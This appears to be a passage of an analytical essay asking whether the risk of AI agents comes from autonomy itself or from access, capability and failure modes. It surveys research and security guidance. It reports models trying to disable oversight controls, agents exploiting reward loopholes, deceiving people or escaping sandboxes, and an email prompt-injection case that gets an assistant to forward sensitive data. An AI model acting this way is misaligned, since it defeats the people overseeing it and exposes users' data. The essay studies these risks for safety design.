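# Whether the danger of autonomous AI lies in its autonomy or in the access, capabilities and faults that come with it

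## What autonomy, capability, access and failure mean here

An autonomous AI system acts without a person approving each step. Most such systems today are AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) calls tools that read files, run code, send email or move money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for such agents. Tools that change something outside the model, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads, so the figures reflect what developers install and are only indirect evidence of what agents do.

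Few people deny that such systems can do damage, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control a user gives an agent, the more risks arise. Stein argues that an agent's tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, but that whether this tendency leads to harm depends on the tools the agent can use. Others locate the danger in the model's capabilities or its faults. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because people use the same words differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even "agent" has no standard definition: OpenAI defines it by the ability to accomplish tasks independently, and Anthropic by a model's direction of its own process and tool use. "Autonomy" causes more confusion, because people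 on opposite sides of the dispute use it to mean different things.

### One agent in four set-ups

Suppose a company keeps its customer records, orders and invoices in a database maintained by an AI agent. The agent removes duplicate entries, archives old orders, repairs broken fields and rewrites slow queries. The company can have an employee read and approve every command before it runs, or it can let commands run immediately. It can also connect the agent either to a test copy, which staff can rebuild in an afternoon, or to the live system the business depends on. Suppose that in each of these four set-ups, the agent mistakenly issues the same command to delete records the company still needs.

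| | Test copy | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each command | The employee may catch the error. If not, staff rebuild the copy. | The records survive only if the employee catches the error. |
| Commands run at once | The copy loses the records and staff rebuild it. | The company loses the records before anyone has looked. |

The model is the same in every cell, and so is its mistake. (The test copy is not quite harmless. If staff made it from real records, it holds real names and addresses, and an agent can leak those from a copy as easily as from the original.)

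*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. Only autonomy changes between the upper row of the table and the lower. In practice, the change may be a line in a settings file. Stein likewise says that autonomy depends on how someone has configured a system, not on its tools. The voice assistants Alexa and Siri go back to the user at most steps, while a user can set the coding agent Claude Code to complete many steps from a single prompt.

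*Access* is everything a system can reach and use: tools, data, network connections, permissions and resources. Moving the agent from the test copy to the live system changes its access. A *permission* is a formal grant to take a kind of action. The company could withdraw the agent's permission to delete but let it keep reading and editing. The agent would still work on the live system without anyone approving its actions, but the mistaken deletion would fail because the database would reject the command. Forbidding deletion in the agent's instructions would not block the command, because the database would still carry it out. *Resources* are the money, computing power, accounts and other assets that a system can spend or use. A cap on the agent's cloud bill changes only its resources.

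*Capability* is what a system can do if it has the means, whether or not anyone allows it. If the company switches to a stronger model but keeps the same credentials and approval rule, an agent that could correct single fields may now be able to redesign the whole database. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, distinguishes capability, which is a property of the machine, from permission, which is a relation between the machine and the place where it works. A robot that can administer medication is not automatically authorized to do so in a clinic.

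A *failure mode* is a way in which a system goes wrong. The database agent might treat two customers with the same name as one. It might delete the backups when told to cut storage costs. It might follow a hostile instruction that an outsider has typed into a comment field, an attack called prompt injection. The company can fix one of these without fixing the others, for example by making the agent compare addresses before it merges two customers. *Propensity* is how readily a system behaves in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can. Two agents may both be able to delete the backups, but one might do it every time the disk fills up and the other almost never. *Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system does and to correct or stop it in time. Approval is one form, but a readable log and a working off-switch are others, so a highly autonomous agent can still have decent oversight.

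Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, read the source code of ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored each on several attributes. Five reached the top score on three attributes: they could execute arbitrary code, in an unconstrained environment, without ever consulting the user. GPT-Academic had equally wide access but always consulted its user, while AutoTx never consulted anyone but had only pre-configured tools and ran inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer. The scores are rough, and the three raters agreed only weakly on the range of actions (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the scores suggest that these factors are separable and that developers often combine high levels of them. An accident with a typical agent will therefore tend to involve all of them, which makes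 it hard to say afterwards which one caused it.

Cihon and colleagues count all of these attributes as part of autonomy. On their scale, a company raises its agent's autonomy by moving it out of a container and onto the machine that runs the live database, even if an employee still approves every command. Someone who uses the word this way will naturally find autonomy dangerous, because it includes access.

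### Changing only the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy narrowly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of accepting it as a by-product of better models. To show this, it gives an example in which only the user's role changes, through five levels. The model can operate a computer through its graphical interface, and its tools are interface navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing. The agent and user share an ordinary computer, and the user always asks for help working out what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the database.

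| Role of the user | The research request | The database |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions. | An administrator writes the clean-up script and the agent completes lines of it. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part. | The administrator merges customers while the agent archives orders. |
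| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for direction. The user can pause it and request changes. | The agent asks which of two tables holds the correct addresses. |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches a consequential action. | The agent asks before it deletes a table. |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. | The agent works alone and the administrator watches the log. |

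At the approver level, the user may specify in advance which actions need approval. The company's rule that an employee must approve every command is the broadest form of this level.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

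Their levels are not a ranking by danger, and they do not present them as one. They think the risks of an observer-level agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment whose effects cannot reach the outside world. In the database example, this is the agent that runs on the test copy without approval. They also imagine two agents, one that can earn revenue alone and one that needs a user's approval to do so. They say the two carry similar risks if approval takes only a simple click.

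Autonomy is harder to separate from capability and access in practice than in definition. At the approver level, the agent often has to work out which actions are consequential enough to ask about, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard. How often the user is consulted then depends on the agent's judgement, which is a capability, unless software outside the agent holds back every command of a given type. Access matters too, because the certificates they propose, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, would need renewal whenever its tools change, for example when it gains a tool that can manipulate a database. The test they suggest for autonomy measures how much help an agent needs. An evaluator first lets the agent work alone, then adds human help until it succeeds, and an agent that succeeds alone is rated level five, the highest. A very able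 agent designed to ask before every step would therefore get the top rating, although by their definition it has little autonomy.

### What an agent can do and what its owner allows

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, base *Separating Capability from Permission* on how firms treat staff, where an employee may be fully able to do a job alone and still have to ask first. They give every agent one grade for capability and another for allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 people set the goals and limits but no longer approve single actions, and at A5 the organisation sets policy and delegates the decisions. An agent's capability grade determines the highest autonomy level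 it can be given, and a risk-based decision procedure then selects a level at or below that maximum.

One of the systems Zheng and colleagues have deployed closely resembles the database agent. It looks after a data platform that takes in sensor readings from drilling. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to sub-agents that locate the missing data, read the job logs to find the cause and start a repair. Each sub-agent rates C3, but the whole system rates C4 because the agents together break a goal into steps and coordinate them. A company that graded only the parts would therefore underrate the system. Despite the C4 rating, Zheng and colleagues run it at A3, because a backfill job, which reloads missing data, can corrupt the processes that depend on that data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste a lot of computing power. They could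 also run the same system at A2, where it would recommend repairs and staff would carry them out, and its capability grade would stay the same.

Their other example is a system that helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It rates C3 and runs at A2, because engineers have no independent source to check its answers against and can't correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

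The distinction is sound, but the scale for allowed autonomy measures more than autonomy. Between A3 and A4, an agent loses its step-by-step supervision, gains a wider scope and may begin to take irreversible actions. If accidents rose after such a move, we could not tell from the grades which change was responsible. Zheng and colleagues also do not report a trial of one agent at two levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission from autonomy more precisely. An agent may have permission to take part in an action and still face a separate limit on how independently the action goes ahead: it may be restricted to proposing the action, allowed to execute it after approval, or allowed to execute it alone within set bounds. The company could then change who must approve a deletion while leaving the database agent's right to delete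 unchanged.

### Three things that "autonomous" can mean

So far autonomy has meant acting without approval, which takes no intelligence. For decades, companies have relied on scheduled scripts that act without approval, such as one that deletes year-old log entries.

In another use of the word, an autonomous system chooses the means. The company complains that the monthly sales report takes too long and lets the agent decide how to speed it up. The agent might add an index, rewrite the query, or delete old orders so that there is less to search. An agent can choose the means and still need approval before it runs the script it has written. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how far the model controls the flow of the program. They come close to this sense when they reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints.

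In the most demanding sense of autonomy, the system chooses its own goals. The database agent would be autonomous in this sense if it adopted the goal of reducing how much the company knows about its customers, which nobody had given it, and began purging records. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, where a fully autonomous AI can develop its own objectives. Mitchell and colleagues' paper has almost the same title but objects to a different kind of system. A database agent that writes and runs any code it chooses to speed up the sales report is fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, but not by Adewumi and colleagues', because the company set the goal.

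Autonomy was already an ambiguous term in 1995, when Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* distinguished executive from motivational autonomy, which is roughly the difference between choosing means and choosing goals. According to *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the confusion arises because researchers in AI and robotics usually mean working towards a fixed goal without human guidance, whereas philosophers mean choosing one's own goal. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, links the stronger notion to fears of a superintelligence with its own interests. On his account, such a machine would have to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons need only the milder kind, in which people cede control within some domain.

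Even careful definitions mix different senses of autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) usefully separate autonomy from an agent's efficacy, generality and goal complexity. But they describe autonomous agents as able to determine and execute sequences of action independently. Determining the sequence is choosing the means, and executing it independently is acting without approval, and the company in the example can grant either without the other.

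Means and goals also overlap. An agent told to speed up the sales report may set itself the goal of freeing disk space, and then of getting permission to delete files. Each is a means to the assigned goal and also a goal that nobody assigned. An employee who approves each command may not know what it is for.

*Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats autonomy as relative to a goal, a needed resource and another party. The database agent may be independent of the administrator when it archives orders but wholly dependent on her for passwords, so calling it autonomous tells an engineer very little unless we also say in what respect and from whom. The word is most useful when it means only acting without approval, and the choice of means and the choice of goals are named separately.

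### The question in exact form

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. H(a, c, x, f) is the expected harm from a system with autonomy a, capability c, access x and failure modes f, over a given amount of work. The amount of work has to stay fixed because an agent that never waits for approval gets through more commands in a day, so it could do more harm per day even if no single command were riskier.

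On the live system, the effect of removing approval is

H(no approval, c, live, f) − H(approval, c, live, f).

For an agent that needs no approval, the effect of moving it from the test copy to the live system is

H(no approval, c, live, f) − H(no approval, c, test, f).

The effect of a stronger model or a repaired fault can be described as a similar difference in expected harm. The claim that autonomy itself is the danger then means that removing approval adds a good deal of expected harm across the range of models, faults and levels of access that companies actually use. The claim that access is the danger means that removing approval adds little expected harm while the agent can reach only the test copy. Removing approval may add far more harm with one model or fault than with another.

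How much does the expected harm change if one factor changes and the others stay fixed? Given how much useful work each restriction prevents, which factor should engineers work on?

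## The view that autonomy itself is the danger

If autonomy itself is the danger, risk should rise as people hand over more control, even when a system's tools and faults stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face come closest to claiming this. They rank agents on a five-level scale adapted from a blog post about Hugging Face's own library for building agents. The right-hand column applies the scale to the database agent.

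| Level | What the model controls | The database agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | It summarises last month's orders and a fixed program prints the summary. |
| 2. Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sends each record to a "duplicate" or a "clean" queue. |
| 3. Tool call | How a function runs, including the values it receives | It picks the two records that the merge function will combine. |
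| 4. Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, and whether to go on | It merges, archives and repairs until it judges the clean-up finished. |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | It writes its own clean-up program and runs it. |

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research, and noted which values people invoke when they promote or criticise agents. They settled on fourteen, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They judged how each would be affected as the level rises, but did not measure harm at these levels.

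Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. A model that invents facts will do so even as a simple processor. Autonomy makes other risks worse. Staff can trace and reverse a router's mistake, whereas a fully autonomous agent may act on an invented scenario that nobody can check. Risks to privacy, safety and security also grow with each level of autonomy. For other values, such as efficiency, both benefits and risks grow, since an agent that runs a whole workflow saves more time but takes longer to debug.

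These judgements are informed but not entirely consistent. Mitchell and colleagues rate the effect of autonomy on equity as mixed in their main text but as purely harmful in their appendix. More importantly, several factors change together as the level of autonomy rises. In a single sentence, they trace the safety risk to broader system access, longer chains of action and reduced oversight. Their example of an agent that could drain a bank account depends on the agent's connection to the account. The review makes it plausible that agents at higher levels are riskier, but it doesn't show how much of the extra risk comes from autonomy. To work that out, we need arguments about what changes when nobody approves the agent's steps.

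### Errors that nobody catches

The simplest argument concerns the length of unsupervised work.

1. A model makes mistakes, and a long task gives it many chances to make one.
2. Later steps start from the results of earlier ones.
3. If nobody checks the steps, a mistake stays in place and later steps build on it.
4. So the longer an agent works unchecked, the likelier a wrong result becomes and the more work it takes to undo.

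Suppose the database agent merges two customers who share a name. It then moves both sets of orders to the merged record, deletes the address it takes to be old and sends the next invoices to the wrong house. Every step after the first is reasonable given the one before it. An employee who sees the merge can cancel it in seconds, but if nobody notices until a customer complains, someone has to reconstruct both accounts.

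The risk of failure can grow quickly with the number of steps an agent takes. If the agent gets each step wrong with probability p, mistakes are independent, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job, then a job of n steps comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and 100 steps, that is about 37%. If a checker catches a share q of the mistakes, the probability becomes (1 − p(1 − q))^n, so catching four mistakes in five raises it to about 82%.

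The assumptions are crude, because agents sometimes notice their own mistakes and sometimes repeat one mistaken belief through a whole job. But the formula does show that the benefit of approval comes entirely from q, which is zero for an employee who clicks "approve" without reading. An automatic test that counts customers before and after each merge could catch the same error without a person. So the argument counts against unchecked steps, and against autonomy only where human approval is the best check available.

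*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for auditing AI systems, lists as one risk of agents that they can act too fast for people to meaningfully oversee each decision. A company can slow an agent down enough for a person to review each decision, but then it loses much of the reason for using an agent.

### Failures that nobody listed

A second argument for the view starts with the errors that no one has listed. A checker can look for known kinds of error only if someone has listed them.

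1. Engineers can block in advance only the harmful actions they have thought of.
2. A system that chooses its own means will sometimes take an action they did not think of.
3. Some of these actions do harm.
4. A person who sees such an action before it runs may recognise the harm even though no rule describes it. Without that person, nothing stops the action.

Listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else helps a great deal, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that operations which look safe individually can combine in harmful ways. For example, the database agent may have permission to read customer records and to write files to a folder that suppliers can open. Neither permission is alarming by itself, but together they let the agent share the customer list with suppliers. With several agents there are more possible combinations, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* warns of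 behaviour that no single agent intended.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI safety standards, makes the more general claim that systems with more autonomy pose all the risks of systems with less, plus others. People can misuse even a system near the bottom of its six-level autonomy scale. Higher up, a system that learns while it operates can also exploit loopholes in its reward, one that cooperates with people and other systems can deceive them into unauthorised actions, and one that can modify or copy itself may break out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and spread. The catalogue advises companies that supply general-purpose models to recommend against using them to build highly autonomous systems, or even to forbid it.

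The superset claim is about kinds of risk, and a longer list of risks doesn't imply more expected harm. An agent with ten ways to go wrong on the test copy may do less damage than an agent with two on the live system. Autonomy can also remove risks. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention robots that defuse bombs, which keep people away from the explosion. Nor does every risk carry over from one level to the next. Systems at the second level are opaque, while every higher level is transparent by definition, so a risk that comes from opacity should disappear above the second level. Gipiškis and colleagues also say they define their levels by capability and grade supervision separately, so their claim is at least as much about what a system can do as about whether anyone approves it.

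Adewumi and colleagues extend the argument from unlisted failures to cover goals. They distinguish three levels of autonomy. Systems at the lowest level only achieve the objectives they are given, systems at the middle level adapt to changes in their surroundings, and fully autonomous systems set their own goals. They worry most that a fully autonomous system, working without responsible human oversight, would replace its assigned goal with one that is disastrous for humanity. They argue that training such a system to be friendly may not be enough, because researchers have found that training for helpfulness partly conflicts with training for harmlessness.

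As evidence that goals can shift, Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This is good evidence that a model may use drastic means to pursue an assigned goal, but much weaker evidence that it will choose a new one. Adewumi and colleagues also cite a count of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023. They connect the rise with the launch of ChatGPT, a chatbot far below their highest level of autonomy. Several of their twelve arguments, such as those from social bias and poisoned training data, apply to systems at any level of autonomy.

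They say that a lethal weapon at the middle level, which only adapts to its surroundings, would be enough to pose an existential threat if it lacked responsible human oversight. If so, the lack of oversight matters more than the ability to set goals.

### Building a predictor instead of an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger account of how goals go wrong. It argues that current training methods can produce a bad goal even if nobody chooses one. Developers who reward an agent for reaching a goal have to specify that goal, and a specification, like a law, has loopholes. A more capable agent finds more of them. Even a perfect specification may fail, because the agent can learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. A model trained to imitate human text may also learn to pursue the writers'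 goals, and to lie for them as the writers sometimes did.

Bengio and colleagues add the thesis of instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain power. They conclude that an agent with superhuman abilities might permanently escape human control. They argue from the precautionary principle that, because the harm could extend to human extinction and its likelihood is unknown, developers should not proceed until they can show that doing so is safe. If the technology is useful, holding back means giving up benefits, so the argument also depends on the claim that people can get much of the benefit without agents.

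For this, they propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Its world model generates causal theories that fit a body of observations. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the plausible theories. The company could ask the system how likely a command is to destroy records that staff still need, or use it as a guardrail that blocks any command whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Training never rewards the inference machine for what happens after somebody acts on its answers, so it would have no incentive to distort them.

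This proposal depends on dividing agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, narrows the affordances and is meant to have no goals. Human approval is not one of the three parts, and an agent that asks before every step can still have goals and could word its requests to get them approved. Bengio and colleagues therefore make a strong case against systems that pursue goals, but unless autonomy includes pursuing goals, their case does not support the view that autonomy is the danger.

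Their proposal also shows how easily someone could turn a predictor into an agent. As they acknowledge, a person could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. This loop would supply the agency without changing the predictor's knowledge.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have since tried to prove that the predictor itself would be safe. To cause serious harm from behind its guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among those training could produce, and that training does not directly favour them. Under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone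 builds on top of the predictor. It also relies on a process that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the proof, Bengio's organisation LawZero describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

### Losing control when nothing malfunctions

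The arguments so far treat autonomy as a cause of accidents. Some critics object to it even where there is no accident.

1. People have an interest in making certain decisions themselves, or at least in being able to reverse them.
2. When an autonomous system takes over such a decision, people lose this, however well the system decides.
3. The loss is therefore a harm in itself, even if the system never fails.

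Adewumi and colleagues accept a similar view when they say that a fully autonomous AI reduces human agency even in the best case. They reject the idea that people are merely a bottleneck whose removal speeds up progress, because that idea leaves people with nothing meaningful to contribute.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems until the result is an existential catastrophe, even without hostile AI or any sudden advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. No single agent or event causes the outcome. These are scenarios, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, points out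 that they assume uninterrupted technical progress.

The company with the database could lose control in the same way on a small scale. If, after ten years of faultless service, nobody on the staff knows how the records are organised, the company can no longer replace the agent or overrule it. Limiting the agent's access would not have prevented this, since the agent never misused its access. Approving each command would not have helped much either, because an employee who no longer understands the commands she approves has also lost control. The company would have needed staff who could still run the database without the agent. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a serious argument against handing over too much, but a weak argument for requiring human approval of every step.

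The link to approval is much closer for weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. The moral objection is that before a person is killed, somebody should have judged that this person may be killed, and should be answerable for that judgement. A machine cannot be answerable, and the soldier who switched it on made no judgement about this particular victim. So nobody made the judgement, even if the victim was a lawful target and the weapon hit nobody else.

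Better accuracy does not answer this objection. Adewumi and colleagues respond to a moral case for weapons that reliably obey the laws of war by asking whose laws these would be and how anyone would verify the reliability. Those are fair questions, but good answers would show only that the weapon kills the right people. The International Committee of the Red Cross addresses both concerns. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans. Engineers might make a weapon predictable enough to escape the first ban, but the second would still apply if the weapon directly targeted humans. In November 2026, the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate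 a binding treaty.

This is the clearest case in which people object to autonomy in the narrow sense. Even if the sensors, explosive and error rate stay the same, the objection loses most of its force once a person has to judge each strike and has time to do so. The objection also applies without AI, since a landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim. A calculation of expected harm leaves this objection out unless it counts the loss of the human decision as a harm.

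But the objection applies to only some of the things an agent might do. Hardly anyone has a moral interest in personally deciding whether to archive a three-year-old order. Adewumi and colleagues cite a proposal to make meaningful human control a guiding principle for AI in general, but its supporters would have to show, for each kind of decision, why it matters that a person makes it.

### Whether writing code is autonomy or access

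Mitchell and colleagues direct their strongest warning at agents that write and run new code. One objection is that this warning concerns access rather than autonomy. A code interpreter is another tool that widens an agent's access, and a person may still approve just as many of the agent's actions as before. A database agent with a fixed delete function and no supervision is only at the fourth level of their scale, below agents that write new code, but it can still empty the database overnight.

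Their account of security supports the objection, because it explains the danger largely in terms of access. They say that at the lower four levels, developers control the code an agent can access and so can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the fifth level, the agent can create breaches that the developers did not foresee.

Other work on the risks of autonomy also combines autonomy with the access and capabilities that come with it. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) compares older AI programs, standalone language models and agents across eight points of attack. One reason it gives for agents being more exposed is that they can manipulate files, call other software and transact with outside systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the loss of oversight as a risk that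 "scales with the degree of autonomy granted", but the same sentence attributes it to growing capability and broader tool access.

A defender of Mitchell and colleagues can reply that an interpreter is unlike other tools because it lets an agent write code that creates options beyond those people gave it. The defender can add that "fully autonomous" ought to describe a system that can extend its own options in this way. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote, similarly reserves the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. On this definition, an agent's access depends partly on what it decides to do, so access is no longer a separate factor that engineers set in advance.

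The reply is right about the difference, but it succeeds only if the agent can also get past the limits on its access, for example by discovering a forgotten password or exploiting a flaw in the database software. New code normally runs with the permissions of the account that runs it, so the database still rejects any deletion the account is not allowed to make. An interpreter lets the agent do much more within those limits but does not necessarily change them. If there is a real possibility that the agent can get past them, the company cannot rely on its list of what the agent can reach, and it benefits from having a competent person read each script before it runs. If the limits hold, Mitchell and colleagues' warning about code is mostly about access.

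## The view that access and resources are the danger

Security engineers often argue that the danger of an AI agent lies in what it can access. If a database rejects every deletion from the agent's account, for example, the agent can't delete records, whether it has made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or adopted a goal of its own.

1. A system can harm only what it can reach.
2. People set its reach when they connect tools, issue passwords, grant permissions and allot money.
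3. So people can limit the worst it can do without predicting how it will behave.

Let W(x) be the greatest harm that a system with access x could do, over a fixed amount of work, by any sequence of actions its access leaves open. Expected harm can't exceed the harm of the worst possible outcome, so

H(a, c, x, f) ≤ W(x)

for every level of autonomy a, every capability c and every set of failure modes f. Removing approval therefore can't add more than W(x) either. On the test copy, W(x) is an afternoon of rebuilding, plus the cost of a leak if the copy holds real addresses and the agent can send them somewhere. If it can't, it hardly matters whether anyone approves its commands there, and the company can know this without knowing how often the agent errs.

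Taking away access can't increase the worst harm an agent could do, because it only removes options, but it can increase the expected harm. An agent that loses access to the backups can no longer destroy them, but it also can't use them to restore a table it has damaged.

Resources matter because a system can exchange them for more access. An agent with a payment card and permission to open accounts could rent a server or pay a stranger to run an errand, although neither is on the list of tools the company gave it. A spending cap limits all such purchases. It also reduces the worry about instrumental convergence, since a system with reason to gather resources is less dangerous if it can't get many.

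Most objections to the argument are that limiting access doesn't help because the worst case is still too bad, or that access doesn't stay within the limits people set.

### Least privilege

This reasoning long predates AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing mechanisms that control access to stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when somebody has misused a privilege.

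Saltzer and Schroeder thought that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered their principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. Two of the other principles support least privilege. Under "fail-safe defaults", a program can do nothing until someone permits it. If the company forgets to grant the database agent a permission it needs, the agent's work stops and staff soon notice. If the company instead allows everything and forgets one prohibition, nobody may notice until the agent does what the company should have prohibited. Under "complete mediation", the system checks every access to every object, so the database itself has to reject the deletion, and the company can't rely on a sentence in the agent's instructions instead.

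Another of the eight, "separation of privilege", requires two keys for a sensitive action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. An employee's approval can be one of the keys. So a person who thinks access is the danger may still want human approval as an added safeguard for deletions, but see no need for it elsewhere.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and said that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. They also cautioned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms can produce false confidence, because designers can show that nobody can misuse a system only if they have anticipated every threat. This qualifies the third step of the argument, because a company that doesn't have to predict the agent still has to know every route through its own systems, including forgotten administrator accounts.

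### Excessive agency

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". For example, the model may have invented a fact or followed an instruction hidden in an email. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three causes.

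| Cause | OWASP's example | The database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | An agent needs to read documents, but the add-on its developer chose can also modify and delete them. | The tool for archiving orders also has a command that erases whole tables. |
| Excessive permissions | A tool meant only to read data logs in with an account that can also update, insert and delete. | The agent logs in as the administrator although it needs only three tables. |
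| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. | The agent purges old customers without asking anyone. |

Functionality is what a tool offers, and permission is what the system behind the tool allows it to do. OWASP shows the difference with an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The add-on that reads the mailbox can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could prevent this with an add-on that can only read, a login that allows only reading, or a rule that the user must review every message and press "send". The first two safeguards work even if the model follows every instruction in the attacker's email, but the review works only if the user reads the draft.

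OWASP treats autonomy as one of three causes, and the other two are both kinds of access. It doesn't estimate how much harm comes from each, so we can't conclude from the count that access is twice as dangerous as autonomy.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency has since risen from sixth place to third on the list, in the August 2026 edition. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this difference to security teams' efforts to fight prompt injection. It advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and what its output can reach.

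In the press release on the new edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. But an incident counts towards the ranking whichever of the three causes produced it. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, wants enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do", which covers autonomy as well as access.

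### Setting capabilities aside

Security engineers mostly worry about stolen data and broken services. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research apply similar reasoning to much larger harms. They reserve "loss of control" for events ranging from national emergencies, with losses of about $1.4 billion or more, to human extinction. When an agent wipes one company's database, they call it only a "deviation".

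They concede that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal. They set these factors aside because researchers don't agree on which ones a system would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. For instance, many researchers worry about systems that could sustain themselves and spread without human help, but disagree on whether such a system must be able to copy itself. For AI research, Anthropic had set a threshold at the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind had set one at the ability to substantially accelerate AI progress. There is also no accepted way to judge several moderate capabilities that may be dangerous together.

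A policymaker can't wait for answers to all this, so Stix and colleagues recommend acting on three things outside the model.

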